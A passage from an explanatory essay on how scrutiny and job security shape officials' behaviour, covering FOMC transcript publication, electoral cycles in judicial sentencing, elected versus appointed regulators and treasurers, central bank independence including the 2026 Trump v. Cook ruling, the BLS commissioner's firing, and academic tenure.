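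Then a newspaper starts judging her decisions and is right 70 percent of the time. If it criticizes a popular choice, voters still think there is a 46 percent chance that she is infallible, and they keep her. If it criticizes an unpopular choice, the chance falls to 36 percent, and they prefer the challenger. If she follows her advice, she now has a 46 percent chance of drawing criticism that would lose her the job, an expected loss of 0.29. In equilibrium, she therefore ignores her advice about one time in seven.

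If the newspaper held back half its criticism, the expected loss would fall to 0.14, and she would follow her advice again. Scott Ashworth and Kenneth Shotts concluded in 2010 that media commentary can make pandering worse, and that a press that suppresses some bad news about an incumbent can improve her conduct. However, this suppression leaves voters with less information when they choose between her and a challenger.

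Voters can also investigate for themselves, but this takes effort, and Devdariani found that they mostly examine unpopular choices. With the same officials, an unpopular choice is wrong 21 percent of the time and a popular one about half as often. If a fallible official follows unpopular advice, voters then have a 39 percent chance of catching her in a mistake. Her expected loss is 0.25, which is again more than she gains by being honest.

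Devdariani and Alexander Hirsch find that this leads moderately strong incumbents to avoid unpopular choices. Voters wouldn't check an incumbent who was far ahead, since they would gain little by replacing her. In the example, the official would be honest if voters examined both kinds of choice or neither.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

In October 1993 most members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, learned that there were transcripts of debates they had thought private. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to prepare minutes, and had reused the tapes but kept the typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would publish future ones too. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to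 "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Researchers can therefore compare how members spoke before and after they expected an audience. The case resembles that of the owner who watches his buyer's choices, because outsiders can read what each member recommended but can't easily tell whether it was right.

Formal votes are a poor measure of disagreement, because members who argue against a proposal often vote for it. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, report that between 1970 and 2008 members' stated views differed from the final decision 22 percent of the time, but only 7 percent of formal votes were dissents. Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, therefore studied what members said, and found that after 1993 they voiced less dissent about the interest rate and the likely direction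 of future policy.

Iaryczower and colleagues found a similar drop over a longer period. The committee has seven governors based in Washington and twelve presidents of regional banks. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chairman's proposal 29 percent of the time. Disagreement then fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among presidents. But the economy was also changing, so members may have had less to disagree about.

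*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares newer committee members with veterans. As in Holmstrom's model, people about whom little is known have the most to prove, so publishing meeting transcripts should affect newcomers more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, remarked that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed opposes the governors more mildly.

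The study covers 1989 to 1997 and the 19 members who were serving when the news broke. At each meeting, members first discussed the economy, for which they had prepared for weeks, and then had a less scripted discussion of what to do about interest rates. The table compares the change in newcomers' behavior with the change among colleagues who had 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. The differences are given as percentages of the committee's earlier average.

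| After publication, newcomers' | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| use of numbers | +48% | +78% |
| statements | no clear change | −34% |
| questions | no clear change | −52% |
| estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of subjects when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing interest rates. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers both prepare and conform more.

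The evidence for preparation has two weaknesses. Members may quote figures just to look prepared. And when the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, they got an estimate of similar size for numbers in the discussion of the economy, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The result on dissent, which relies on a program's estimates of which topics a member talked about, is also fragile. It lost statistical significance when the program sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40. The fall in statements and questions is firmer because it rests on simple counts.

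Members could also have moved their arguments to unrecorded conversations. Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting. But the results became stronger when the researchers left the governors out, so those visits don't explain the results.

### Did the committee decide better?

To weigh preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the subjects a member raised predicted what colleagues talked about later. After 1993 newcomers became more influential in this sense, especially from one meeting to the next. Their influence on Greenspan's next contribution rose by 2 to 12 percent relative to that of veterans, depending on the measure. The researchers infer that newcomers brought more information to meetings even though they took less part in the discussion. They don't claim that monetary policy improved, and influence over what colleagues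 discuss doesn't show that a member was right.

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate how often members were right. They assume that at each meeting either a tighter or a looser policy was correct, and infer from 5,570 recommendations how well informed each member was, which way she leaned and how much she cared about her reputation. They estimate that when the public can read members' words, members are more likely to recommend the right policy in recessions and somewhat less likely to in booms, with a net improvement if mistakes in both matter equally.

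One explanation for the decline in dissent on the Federal Open Market Committee after 1993 is that members want to look like unbiased experts. A member who habitually favors high or low interest rates moderates her position if outsiders will read it. Some of the lost dissent would then have been bias, and its disappearance would have done the committee little harm.

This is a serious challenge to the view that less dissent means worse decisions, but it depends heavily on the model. Nobody knows what the right interest rate was at each meeting, so the model has to infer it partly from the same recommendations it evaluates. The model also leaves out any change in how hard members prepared.

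Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter knows the right answer. In an experiment published in 2018, Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes gave committee members private information of varying reliability and a reason to want to look well informed. The members then discussed a decision and voted, under different degrees of publicity. Committees pooled their information less well when outsiders could observe them. Members still revealed more than theory predicted, much as the politicians in Woon's experiment pandered less than predicted. The experimenters gave members their information, so publicity couldn't encourage them to prepare, which is the main benefit Hansen and colleagues found.

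The Bank of England has tried to get that benefit without the conformity. Its monetary policy committee had come to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after eight years. Members have to defend their final positions in public but can still try out half-formed ideas in private. However, outsiders will never learn whether a member gave up a good argument on the first day because her colleagues disliked it.

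## Elected and appointed officials compared

Many American officials with fairly technical jobs run for office. Voters in some states choose their judges or the regulators who set electricity prices, and voters in some cities choose the treasurer who manages the city's debt. Elsewhere a governor, legislature or council fills the same posts. Researchers can therefore compare officials who do the same work but answer to different people.

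Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, counted 39 states where sitting trial judges faced periodic elections. Eight held partisan contests, 21 held nonpartisan contests, and ten held *retention elections*, in which voters decide only whether to keep a judge who has no opponent. In another seven states, the governor, the legislature or a commission decided whether to keep a judge.

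Simple comparisons of elected and appointed officials can mislead. A study described in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds* found that courts reversed 11 percent of death sentences in 15 states that elect their judges and 26 percent in seven states that appoint them. Fear of voters might explain this gap, but so might other differences between the states that chose each system. A state where most people support the death penalty might both insist on electing its judges and pass laws that make death sentences hard to overturn. The two systems also attract different people, since a lawyer who hates campaigning may accept an appointment but never run for the job.

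The labels "elected" and "appointed" are also imprecise. Kritzer, in *Appointed or Elected*, studied the 36 states whose constitutions called for electing high-court judges at some point after the Second World War, and found that only slightly more than half of those judges had first won their posts in an election. Many "appointed" judges must later win a retention election. If half of the judges in an electing state were first appointed, and only the way a judge first got the job matters, then comparing that state with an appointing state would show only half of the true difference between elected and appointed judges.

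### Sentencing before an election

Following the same judge through her term avoids most of these problems, because her character, training and state stay the same while the next election gets nearer.

Huber and Gordon studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, robbery and rape in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there first win their seats in partisan elections and then face a retention election every ten years. The study controlled for the defendant's age, sex and race, and for the range recommended by the state's sentencing guidelines, which reflects the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Judges about to face the voters wanted to give sentences 2.9 to 4.3 months longer than judges who had just faced them. The 2.9-month estimate comes from comparing each judge only with herself at different times. Legal minimums and maximums limited the increase in actual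 sentences to about two-thirds of that, or two to three months. The median sentence was about 12 months.

Huber and Gordon considered several other explanations. Judges might become harsher with experience, and the estimate fell to between 1.5 and 2.4 months when the researchers accounted for years on the bench. Prosecutors also run for office, but they serve four-year terms, and judges in the same district come up for a vote in different years, so a prosecutor's campaign can't explain the pattern. Huber and Gordon attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of prison time in these cases to approaching elections. The higher figure is 5.9 percent of the total.

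Judges worry about retention elections even though they hardly ever lose them. Huber and Gordon's explanation is that voters know almost nothing about most judges, so a single bad story can decide how they vote. One Chicago judge lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer. Police unions, victims' groups and reporters will publicize a sentence that looks too light, especially if the offender commits another crime. Few people pay attention to a prisoner who complains that his sentence is too long, because nearly all prisoners do. A judge who wants to avoid trouble therefore errs on the side of harshness, especially as the election approaches. If her annual discount factor is 0.9, losing her job in ten years matters to her only about a third as much as losing it tomorrow.

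Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar cycle in Washington State, where judges run every four years without party labels. They studied 18,447 sentences for murder, rape, robbery and assault between 1995 and 2006. Sentences at the end of a judge's term were 6.8 months longer than those at the beginning, a difference of about 10 percent of the average sentence.

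The timing helps rule out the influence of other officials. Washington's governor and attorney general run in the same years as its judges, but they campaign until November. A judge with no challenger is safe once the deadline for opponents to register passes at the end of July, and unchallenged judges' sentences dropped sharply right after that deadline. Retiring judges showed no cycle in their last term, although they had shown one when they still had to run. There was also no cycle for less serious crimes, which probably matter less to voters, or for sentences in neighboring Oregon, where judges run on a different calendar.

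As elections approached, judges in Washington lengthened sentences mostly by going above the range in the state's guidelines, which they could do if they found something exceptional about a case. The chance of this rose by about 3 percentage points over a judge's term, half its usual level. When Berdejó and Yuchtman recalculated the results as if no judge could go outside the range, the rise in sentence length before elections almost disappeared. Legislators had given judges this power for unusual crimes, but judges were partly using it in response to elections. In 2004, the Supreme Court's *Blakely* decision largely took the power away by requiring a jury to find the exceptional facts, or the defendant to admit them. Most of the sentences in the study came before that ruling, so it doesn't show whether judges later used the upper part of the range instead.

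### States without a cycle

Pennsylvania and Washington are unusual. Dippel and Poyker's *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing* covered more states and found that judges in several of them didn't change their sentencing when they were up for reelection. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Elections Make Judges Less 'Tough-on-Crime' Than Previously Thought*, the study looked at ten states and found that sentencing changed near elections only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina. Dippel and Poyker think competition best explains the difference, because judges become harsher in contested campaigns, but in some states few people ever run against a sitting judge.

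Evidence from Kansas supports this explanation. According to Berdejó and Yuchtman, Gordon and Huber found in 2007 that sentences rose before elections in Kansas counties where judges ran in partisan contests, but not in counties with retention elections. Pennsylvania is harder to explain, since its sitting judges never have an opponent. In Washington, only about 8 percent of the judges who filed for reelection faced an opponent in the primary, so competition there must influence judges mostly through the possibility of a challenge.

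Judges may fear the voters even in a state with no electoral cycle in sentencing, because a judge who sentences the same way every year may be either ignoring public opinion or always following it. The cycle reflects only how pressure from voters changes during a term. Even the Pennsylvania estimate may therefore be too low, since a newly elected judge already knows she will face the voters again. Measuring the constant part of the pressure requires a comparison with judges who hold office under different rules.

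### Who becomes a judge

*Preferences and Incentives of Appointed and Elected Public Officials* (Lim, 2013) compares appointed and elected judges within Kansas. Some districts choose judges in competitive elections, while in others the governor appoints them and voters later decide whether to keep them. All of these judges apply the same criminal law, which removes many of the differences that distort comparisons between states. An earlier draft, *Turnover and Accountability of Appointed and Elected Judges* (Lim, 2008), describes a model that uses judges' sentences and reelection records to estimate their preferences and how much they worry about keeping their posts.

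Lim concluded that both systems can bring sentences close to what voters want. Governors do it by choosing judges with similar views. Elections are worse at picking such people, but they give judges strong reasons to do what voters want once in office. This works only if the job is worth keeping, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. Glaser (2012), a news article about the research, reported that elected judges varied far more in their sentencing than appointed ones, and that their harshness followed the politics of their districts. Two people who commit the same crime in neighboring districts may therefore receive quite different sentences if voters choose the judges.

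These conclusions depend on the model, since nobody can directly observe what sentence a judge would prefer. Other researchers also give elections a bigger role in determining who becomes a judge. In a 2008 study quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center (2025), Paul Brace and Brent Boyea found that, where voters elect the high court, stronger public support for the death penalty produces more conservative judges, who are more likely to uphold death sentences. A judge who upholds a death sentence because she believes in the death penalty isn't pandering, even if her beliefs helped her win the job.

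Harvey and Yntiso (2021), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals*, warn that research on how judges keep their posts needs to pay more attention to this kind of selection. One way to do so is to study the same judges before and after their voters change. *Electoral Connection in Court* (2023) examines what happened after officials redrew judges' districts. Some judges' sentences moved toward the views of their new voters, but judges whose districts had become more conservative sentenced as before, and fewer of them won reelection.

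### Death sentences and party labels

Some reformers want to keep judicial elections but take the parties out of them. *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly, 2014) tests how much the type of election matters, using more than 12,000 decisions by high-court judges in over 2,000 death penalty cases between 1980 and 2006. In a summary published by the London School of Economics (2014), Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly write that nonpartisan elections don't remove public influence from judging, and increase it on prominent issues like the death penalty.

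Party labels could explain this. Lim and Snyder (2012) report in *Elections and the Quality of Public Officials* that people voted closely along party lines when judges ran as party candidates, but not in nonpartisan or retention elections. Their data cover judicial elections in 39 states between 1990 and 2010. A judge whose party usually wins in her state can therefore probably survive an unpopular ruling, while voters may know a judge without a party label only for the one ruling that made the news.

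The other evidence is mixed. A review by the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government concludes that high courts respond more to public opinion when their members run in competitive party elections, and the cycles in Kansas also appeared where judges ran as party candidates. Party elections could make judges more responsive in general while protecting them on a few famous issues, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

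### Pandering or responsiveness

Judges who become harsher before elections are doing what most Americans say they want. Berdejó and Yuchtman report that between 1972 and 2006 about 83 percent of people in a large national survey said their local courts weren't harsh enough. A judge panders only if what she knows about a case supports a shorter sentence, and court records don't show whether it does.

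The sentencing cycle shows that judges are inconsistent. A judge who gives similar offenders different sentences at different times can't think both sentences are best. As Huber and Gordon point out, she is either too harsh near elections or too lenient after them. If the voters are right about punishment, elections improve her decisions, but only for part of her term. Either way, some defendants spend longer in prison than similar ones because they were sentenced closer to an election.

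Whether the voters are right depends partly on what they would think if they knew more. Huber and Gordon describe a 1989 experiment by Julian Roberts and Don Edwards in which people read about a criminal case and the sentence. Almost everyone who read a newspaper account wanted a harsher sentence, but far fewer did among those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings. This suggests that much of the public's demand for harsher sentences comes from knowing too little about the cases. A judge who gives in to that demand against her own reading of the evidence is pandering. But some people may still want harsher punishment after learning all the facts, and a judge has no special authority on how much punishment a robbery deserves.

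Huber and Gordon found no sign that judges who were too harsh for their districts became more lenient before elections, as they should if judges were simply moving closer to their voters. Even the harshest judge in their data added about two and a half months to sentences, although the study could rank judges only by age, sex and experience as a prosecutor, a crude measure of their views. The increase was also largest in liberal districts and close to zero in conservative ones, the opposite of what you would expect if judges were too lenient for conservative voters.

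But in surveys from the 1990s, 80 percent of liberals said that courts weren't harsh enough, compared with 88 percent of conservatives, so judges in liberal districts may have been moving toward their voters after all. The redrawn districts also suggest that elections don't always make judges harsher. Judges in increasingly conservative districts didn't change, so those who moved toward their voters were presumably becoming more lenient.

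*Prosecutor Politics* (2021) estimates that district attorneys also send more people to prison in election years, and that the increase is as large as the effect of replacing a typical district attorney in the state with one harsher than 80 percent of the others. The election-year effect was larger in contested races, and it shrank between 1986 and 2006 as the public became less punitive. Prosecutors therefore seem to have been following voters' views, rather than a fixed belief that harshness wins elections. This doesn't show that they were pandering, because a faithful representative would also follow voters' views.

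A better test would compare each sentence with the opinion of someone who knows the case but has no election to win. Judges from another state could read a sample of the files, without the dates, and say what sentence they would give. If their answers matched the sentences given early in judges' terms, the later ones would look like pandering. Even then, someone who thinks judges in general are too lenient could reasonably reject the result.

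### Electricity prices

The strongest argument for elections concerns regulators. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley and Coate (2003) argue that appointment ties regulation to the other things voters want from the politician who makes the appointment. Suppose 55 percent of voters agree with a governor about taxes, and 70 percent want a regulator who keeps electricity cheap. If voters care more about taxes, the governor can appoint someone who favors the power companies and still win with 55 percent of the vote. That regulator would get 30 percent if he had to run for the job.

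In an overview of research on the subject, Besley reports that households in states that elected their regulators paid about $60 a year less for electricity, at 1992 prices, than households in states that appointed them. The comparison covers 40 states from 1960 to 1997 and accounts for differences in costs and population. But none of those states changed its system during the period, so the data can't show how prices change when a state switches. Something else, such as well-organized consumers, might lead a state both to elect its regulators and to keep prices low.

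Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, tried to account for why states choose to elect or appoint officials. His results suggest that electing the judges involved in regulation still made a difference, but electing the regulators did not. Other estimates that make a similar adjustment find lower prices under elected regulators, so the question remains unsettled.

Low electricity prices also don't prove that a regulator is doing a good job. Once a company has built a power plant, it will usually keep running it at any price that covers its fuel and other running costs. A regulator can therefore please voters by setting a price too low to pay for the next plant. Households notice the lower bill immediately, but a shortage of plants may not appear until after the regulator's term ends. However, if appointed regulators had been letting companies charge too much,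 lower prices would be what voters should have got.

### City treasurers

A city treasurer's work is much harder for voters to judge than an electricity bill. Chicago Policy Review's *IOU* describes Alexander Whalley's study of 352 Californian cities. Cities that elected their treasurers paid 25 percent more to borrow than those that appointed them. This difference might exist only because richer or better-run cities prefer to appoint.

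Whalley dealt with this by comparing cities where a referendum on appointing the treasurer narrowly passed with cities where one narrowly failed. These cities are probably much alike apart from the change, so any difference in their borrowing costs is likely due to it. His working paper, Whalley (2010), estimated that appointing treasurers cut borrowing costs by 13 to 23 percent, mostly because appointed treasurers refinanced expensive debt at lower interest rates. It also estimated that California would save more than $20 million a year if every city with an elected treasurer switched. The published article, *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (Whalley, 2013), raised the estimated reduction in borrowing costs to between 19 and 31 percent.

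This method shows what happened in cities where opinion was almost evenly divided, and the effect might be different elsewhere. It also can't separate incentives from selection, because the switch to appointment changes both who holds the job and how the city judges her. An appointed treasurer may know more about finance, or she may work harder at refinancing because her boss can tell whether she has done it well. Either way, the elected treasurers were probably not pandering, since no group of voters demands expensive debt. They may have neglected a task that few voters would have thanked them for, much as the Chinese civil servants put less effort into work their evaluator didn't assign.

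### Pleasing whoever makes the appointment

Appointed officials also depend on someone's good opinion. A judge who needs a governor to reappoint her has a reason to please him, and Huber and Gordon suspect that review by a governor or commission might also produce sentencing cycles. Her position could be worse than an elected judge's in one respect, because the government is often a party to her cases and the governor will probably notice if it loses.

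There is little evidence that appointed judges give in to this pressure. Hanssen (1999), in *The Effect of Judicial Institutions on Uncertainty and the Rate of Litigation*, starts from the usual view among scholars that appointed judges are more independent than elected ones. Independent judges may be harder to predict, and people go to court more often when they disagree about who will win. Suppose a case is worth $100,000 and a trial costs each side $8,000. A plaintiff who thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning expects to gain $62,000 from a trial and won't settle for less. A defendant who thinks her chance is 50 percent expects a trial to cost him $58,000 and won't offer more, so they go to court. If both thought her chance was 60 percent, they could settle for anything between $52,000 and $68,000.

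On balance, Hanssen found more litigation in states that appoint their judges. This could be because appointed judges are more independent, but people may also sue more often in those states for other reasons. By contrast, Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne report in *Implementation of Anti-Discrimination Policy* (2013) that workers filed significantly fewer discrimination charges between 1973 and 2000 in states that appoint judges. Workers may expect less sympathy from a judge who doesn't need their votes, but the difference could also reflect how much discrimination there was or how willing people were to complain.

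Choi, Gulati and Posner (2007) didn't find that appointed judges performed better overall than elected ones, though independence might be expected to improve appointed judges' work. They used the opinions of state high courts to measure judges' effort, skill and independence.

The public seems to prefer elections. *Elections Improve Support for State Trial Court Judges in the United States*, by Stone and Olson, reports two nationally representative survey experiments. In the first, people favored elected judges over appointed ones. But how judges were chosen made no difference to how legitimate people thought the courts were. A state that stopped electing its judges might therefore annoy its voters without reducing their trust in the courts.

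## Independence, fixed terms and tenure

An appointed judge may still have to please a governor. A country can prevent this through *insulation*, meaning rules that stop anyone's opinion of an official from deciding whether she keeps her post. Examples are a long fixed term, a ban on dismissing her without a serious reason, or a post for life. An insulated official can keep her job without pandering, but also without behaving well, and nobody can easily replace her if she turns out to be lazy, corrupt or hostile to the public's aims. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the result then depends entirely on whether she already wants what the public wants.

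Few officials are completely insulated. Someone who can't dismiss an official may still control her budget, her reappointment or her next job, or attack her in public.

### Why a government might tie its own hands

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling about the Federal Reserve, Chief Justice John Roberts recounts how the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. He writes that Congress realized it would have to "tie its own hands" and let someone else issue the currency.

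Kenneth Rogoff gave a formal version of this argument in 1985. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are set, a little extra inflation makes labor cheaper and temporarily raises output, so the government is tempted to allow it. Firms and workers foresee this and agree on higher wages, so the country gets more inflation and no extra output. This can happen even if the public isn't wrong about anything, unlike in the models of pandering.

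Suppose a government wants output to be 2 percent above its normal level, and one point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1 percent. Unforeseeable shocks typically move output 2 percent up or down. The yearly harm to the public is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between actual and desired output. A central banker who shares the public's preferences produces average inflation of 2 percent and offsets half of each shock, and the expected harm is 10. A central banker who gives inflation three times as much weight as the public does produces average inflation of about 0.7 percent and offsets a quarter of each shock, and the expected harm falls to 6.9. One who cares only about inflation produces no inflation but offsets none of the shocks, and the expected harm is 8.

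Rogoff concluded that a government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does but still cares about output. She needs independence because the government would want to overrule her in every recession. Independence alone would achieve nothing here, since a banker with the public's preferences would produce 2 percent inflation however secure her job was.

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, objected that central bankers don't try to push output above normal. Another argument for independence doesn't assume that they do. Low interest rates produce jobs quickly and inflation later, so a politician facing an election has a reason to want them even when they are a mistake.

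### Does independence lower inflation?

In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries. Between 1955 and 1988, prices rose about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least. Growth and unemployment were no worse in countries with independent banks. Output didn't fluctuate more there either, although Rogoff's theory implies that it should.

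Countries choose their central bank laws for reasons that may also affect inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other lenders, who lose from inflation, press for both independent central banks and stable prices. If so, a country that copied Germany's law but had no similar lobby might gain little. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade.

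A central bank's independence in law can also differ from its independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti reported in 1992 that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. Political interference would produce this pattern, but governments may also dismiss governors because inflation is high.

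Later studies have more data and mostly find that central bank independence lowers inflation. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reviewed 59 studies in 2010 and found that journals had favored positive findings, but a real effect remained after they corrected for this. In 2020 Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, using data from 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. Many of these countries made their central banks more independent in the 1990s while also opening their markets and reforming their budgets, so the effect of independence is hard to isolate.

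Thomas Drechsel measured political pressure directly, using presidents' archived schedules to count their contacts with Federal Reserve officials. He found about 160 under Richard Nixon and six under Bill Clinton. Presidents also contact the Fed for other reasons, such as a banking crisis, so Drechsel relied on the period before the 1972 election, when Nixon's tapes show him pushing the chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money. He estimated that six months of pressure at half Nixon's level eventually raises prices by about 8 percent, with no clear gain in output. This estimate depends heavily on one episode, and inflation in the early 1970s also had other causes.

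Nixon couldn't simply fire Burns. His aides instead planted a false newspaper story that Burns wanted a large pay raise while he was urging restraint on everyone else.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

No president tried to fire a Federal Reserve governor in the bank's first 111 years. In August 2025 Donald Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. She denies it. In a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), she called the allegation a pretext for punishing her for refusing to give in to political pressure over interest rates.

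Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, the government's argument that the president alone decides what counts as cause, and let Governor Lisa Cook stay in office while she sues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that courts can review the president's reasons, that these must meet a substantial threshold, and that a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The justices didn't decide whether the allegations against Cook would be sufficient cause if true.

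According to the official summary published with the ruling, a governor who could be removed for any alleged misstep would know it, and that knowledge would weigh on her when she spoke and voted. The threat of removal can therefore influence an official even if nobody carries it out.

The ruling left the president free to try again with a proper procedure. In October 2026 he set up a committee of three of his own appointees to examine the charges. It scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December (Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026). In early November both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook*, 2026). On 17 November Cook's lawyers released a letter saying she wouldn't attend and calling the committee a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses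 to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The committee can continue without her.

The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, over the cost of renovating two buildings. It dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice of successor. According to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026), Powell is apparently staying on the board as an ordinary governor so that Trump can't fill his seat.

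### The case against independent agencies

On the day it protected Cook, the Court removed the same kind of protection from members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired its two Democratic members in March 2025, saying their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the firings by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect such officials.

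The majority argues that voters can hold a president responsible for what the government does only if he controls the people who do it. If he can't dismiss them, it says, he can blame them, they can ignore him, and the public doesn't know whom to punish. The official summary adds that officials who are free of the president often become more subservient to Congress.

This is a serious objection, but presidential control doesn't give voters much control over a particular agency. A president can win elections on other issues, as can a governor who appoints electricity regulators.

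In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the new rule. The majority justifies the exemption by history, treating the Fed as a successor to the early national banks, which were also independent of the president. Central banking theory gives a different reason, the delay between low interest rates and inflation, but other agencies face similar delays. For instance, a regulator who approves a harmful merger may have left office before prices rise.

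The ruling probably affects dozens of agencies. SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. Wilcox* and *Trump v. Boyle* report that the Court had already let Trump keep members of the labor relations, merit systems and consumer safety boards out of office during their lawsuits. Congress can still use weaker protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority to approve decisions. Either would limit what one party can do but might also leave the agency unable to act.

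### The people who count the jobs

Officials who produce statistics need insulation for a different reason: the public uses their figures to judge everyone else. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to The Tribune's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*. Within hours Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. Camino Gonzalez (2025), in *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*, noted that Trump called the figures "rigged" but gave no evidence.

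The Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely revises its monthly figures because many employers answer its survey late. It belongs to the Labor Department but works without its direction, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* notes that its staff are mostly career civil servants. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, said that a commissioner sees the monthly figures only after they are final. McEntarfer was about a year and a half into a four-year term when she was fired, but the law that sets the term allows earlier removal without requiring a reason.

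The firing doesn't show that anyone has changed a number since, but it may still make the numbers less useful. Suppose people think the job market is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an honest bureau reports a good figure in 90 percent of strong months and 20 percent of weak ones. A good figure then raises the chance that the market is strong to 82 percent. If people think there is a one in three chance that the bureau would publish a good figure whatever the state of the market, the same report raises it only to 67 percent. A president who frightens his statisticians therefore finds it harder to convince people of good news, even when it is true.

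Argentina's government took control of the price index in 2007, after which official inflation fell well below independent estimates. Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that actual inflation was about three times the official rate. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over its data.

### Before and after tenure

A university can dismiss a professor with *tenure* only for grave reasons, such as serious misconduct. Most American universities decide after about six years whether to grant tenure or let the person go. Defenders usually argue that job security lets professors pursue ideas that their colleagues dislike or that will probably fail, while critics reply that it also lets them stop working.

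In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Edward Van Wesep tested whether economists take more risks after tenure. They followed everyone who passed through the top 50 economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Both the number of papers and the share that became highly cited peaked around tenure and then fell steadily for ten years, while the number of poorly cited papers rose. If economists had been taking more risks, highly cited papers should have become more common too.

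*Tenure and research trajectories* (2025), by Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues, covers more than 12,000 American faculty members in 15 disciplines. Their research output rose steeply and peaked just before tenure. Afterwards it stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but declined substantially in fields such as mathematics and sociology. Researchers produced more novel work after tenure, but fewer highly cited papers.

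The difference between fields may be due to money. A chemist with tenure still needs grants to pay for her laboratory, so other scientists keep judging her work, while a mathematician can manage without grants.

Part of the decline may also be due to luck. Universities grant tenure to people whose recent work looks good, including some who had a few unusually good years. Their output would fall afterwards even if tenure had no effect. But this should happen in laboratory fields too, so it can't be the whole explanation.

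Citations are a form of approval, so a tenured professor who writes what her field doesn't want to hear may get few of them, whether or not she is right. These studies show that tenured researchers please their colleagues less often, which tenure is partly meant to allow, but they can't show whether the less popular work was good.

Some evidence suggests that patience works better when a review eventually follows. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two groups of accomplished life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported one group for five years at a time and tolerated early failure. The other group relied on government grants with shorter terms and more closely defined projects. The Institute's scientists produced about twice as many papers among the most cited 1 percent, and also more flops. However, the Institute chose its own scientists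 and funded them generously, and matching them with similar scientists can't fully correct for that.

Lorne Carmichael argued in 1988 that tenure is also useful because professors choose their own colleagues. If a university could replace a professor with someone better, she would have a reason to recommend weaker candidates, much as a frightened ruler prefers a mediocre minister. Tenure lets her recommend people who are better than she is without risking her job.

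### Judges who want a better job

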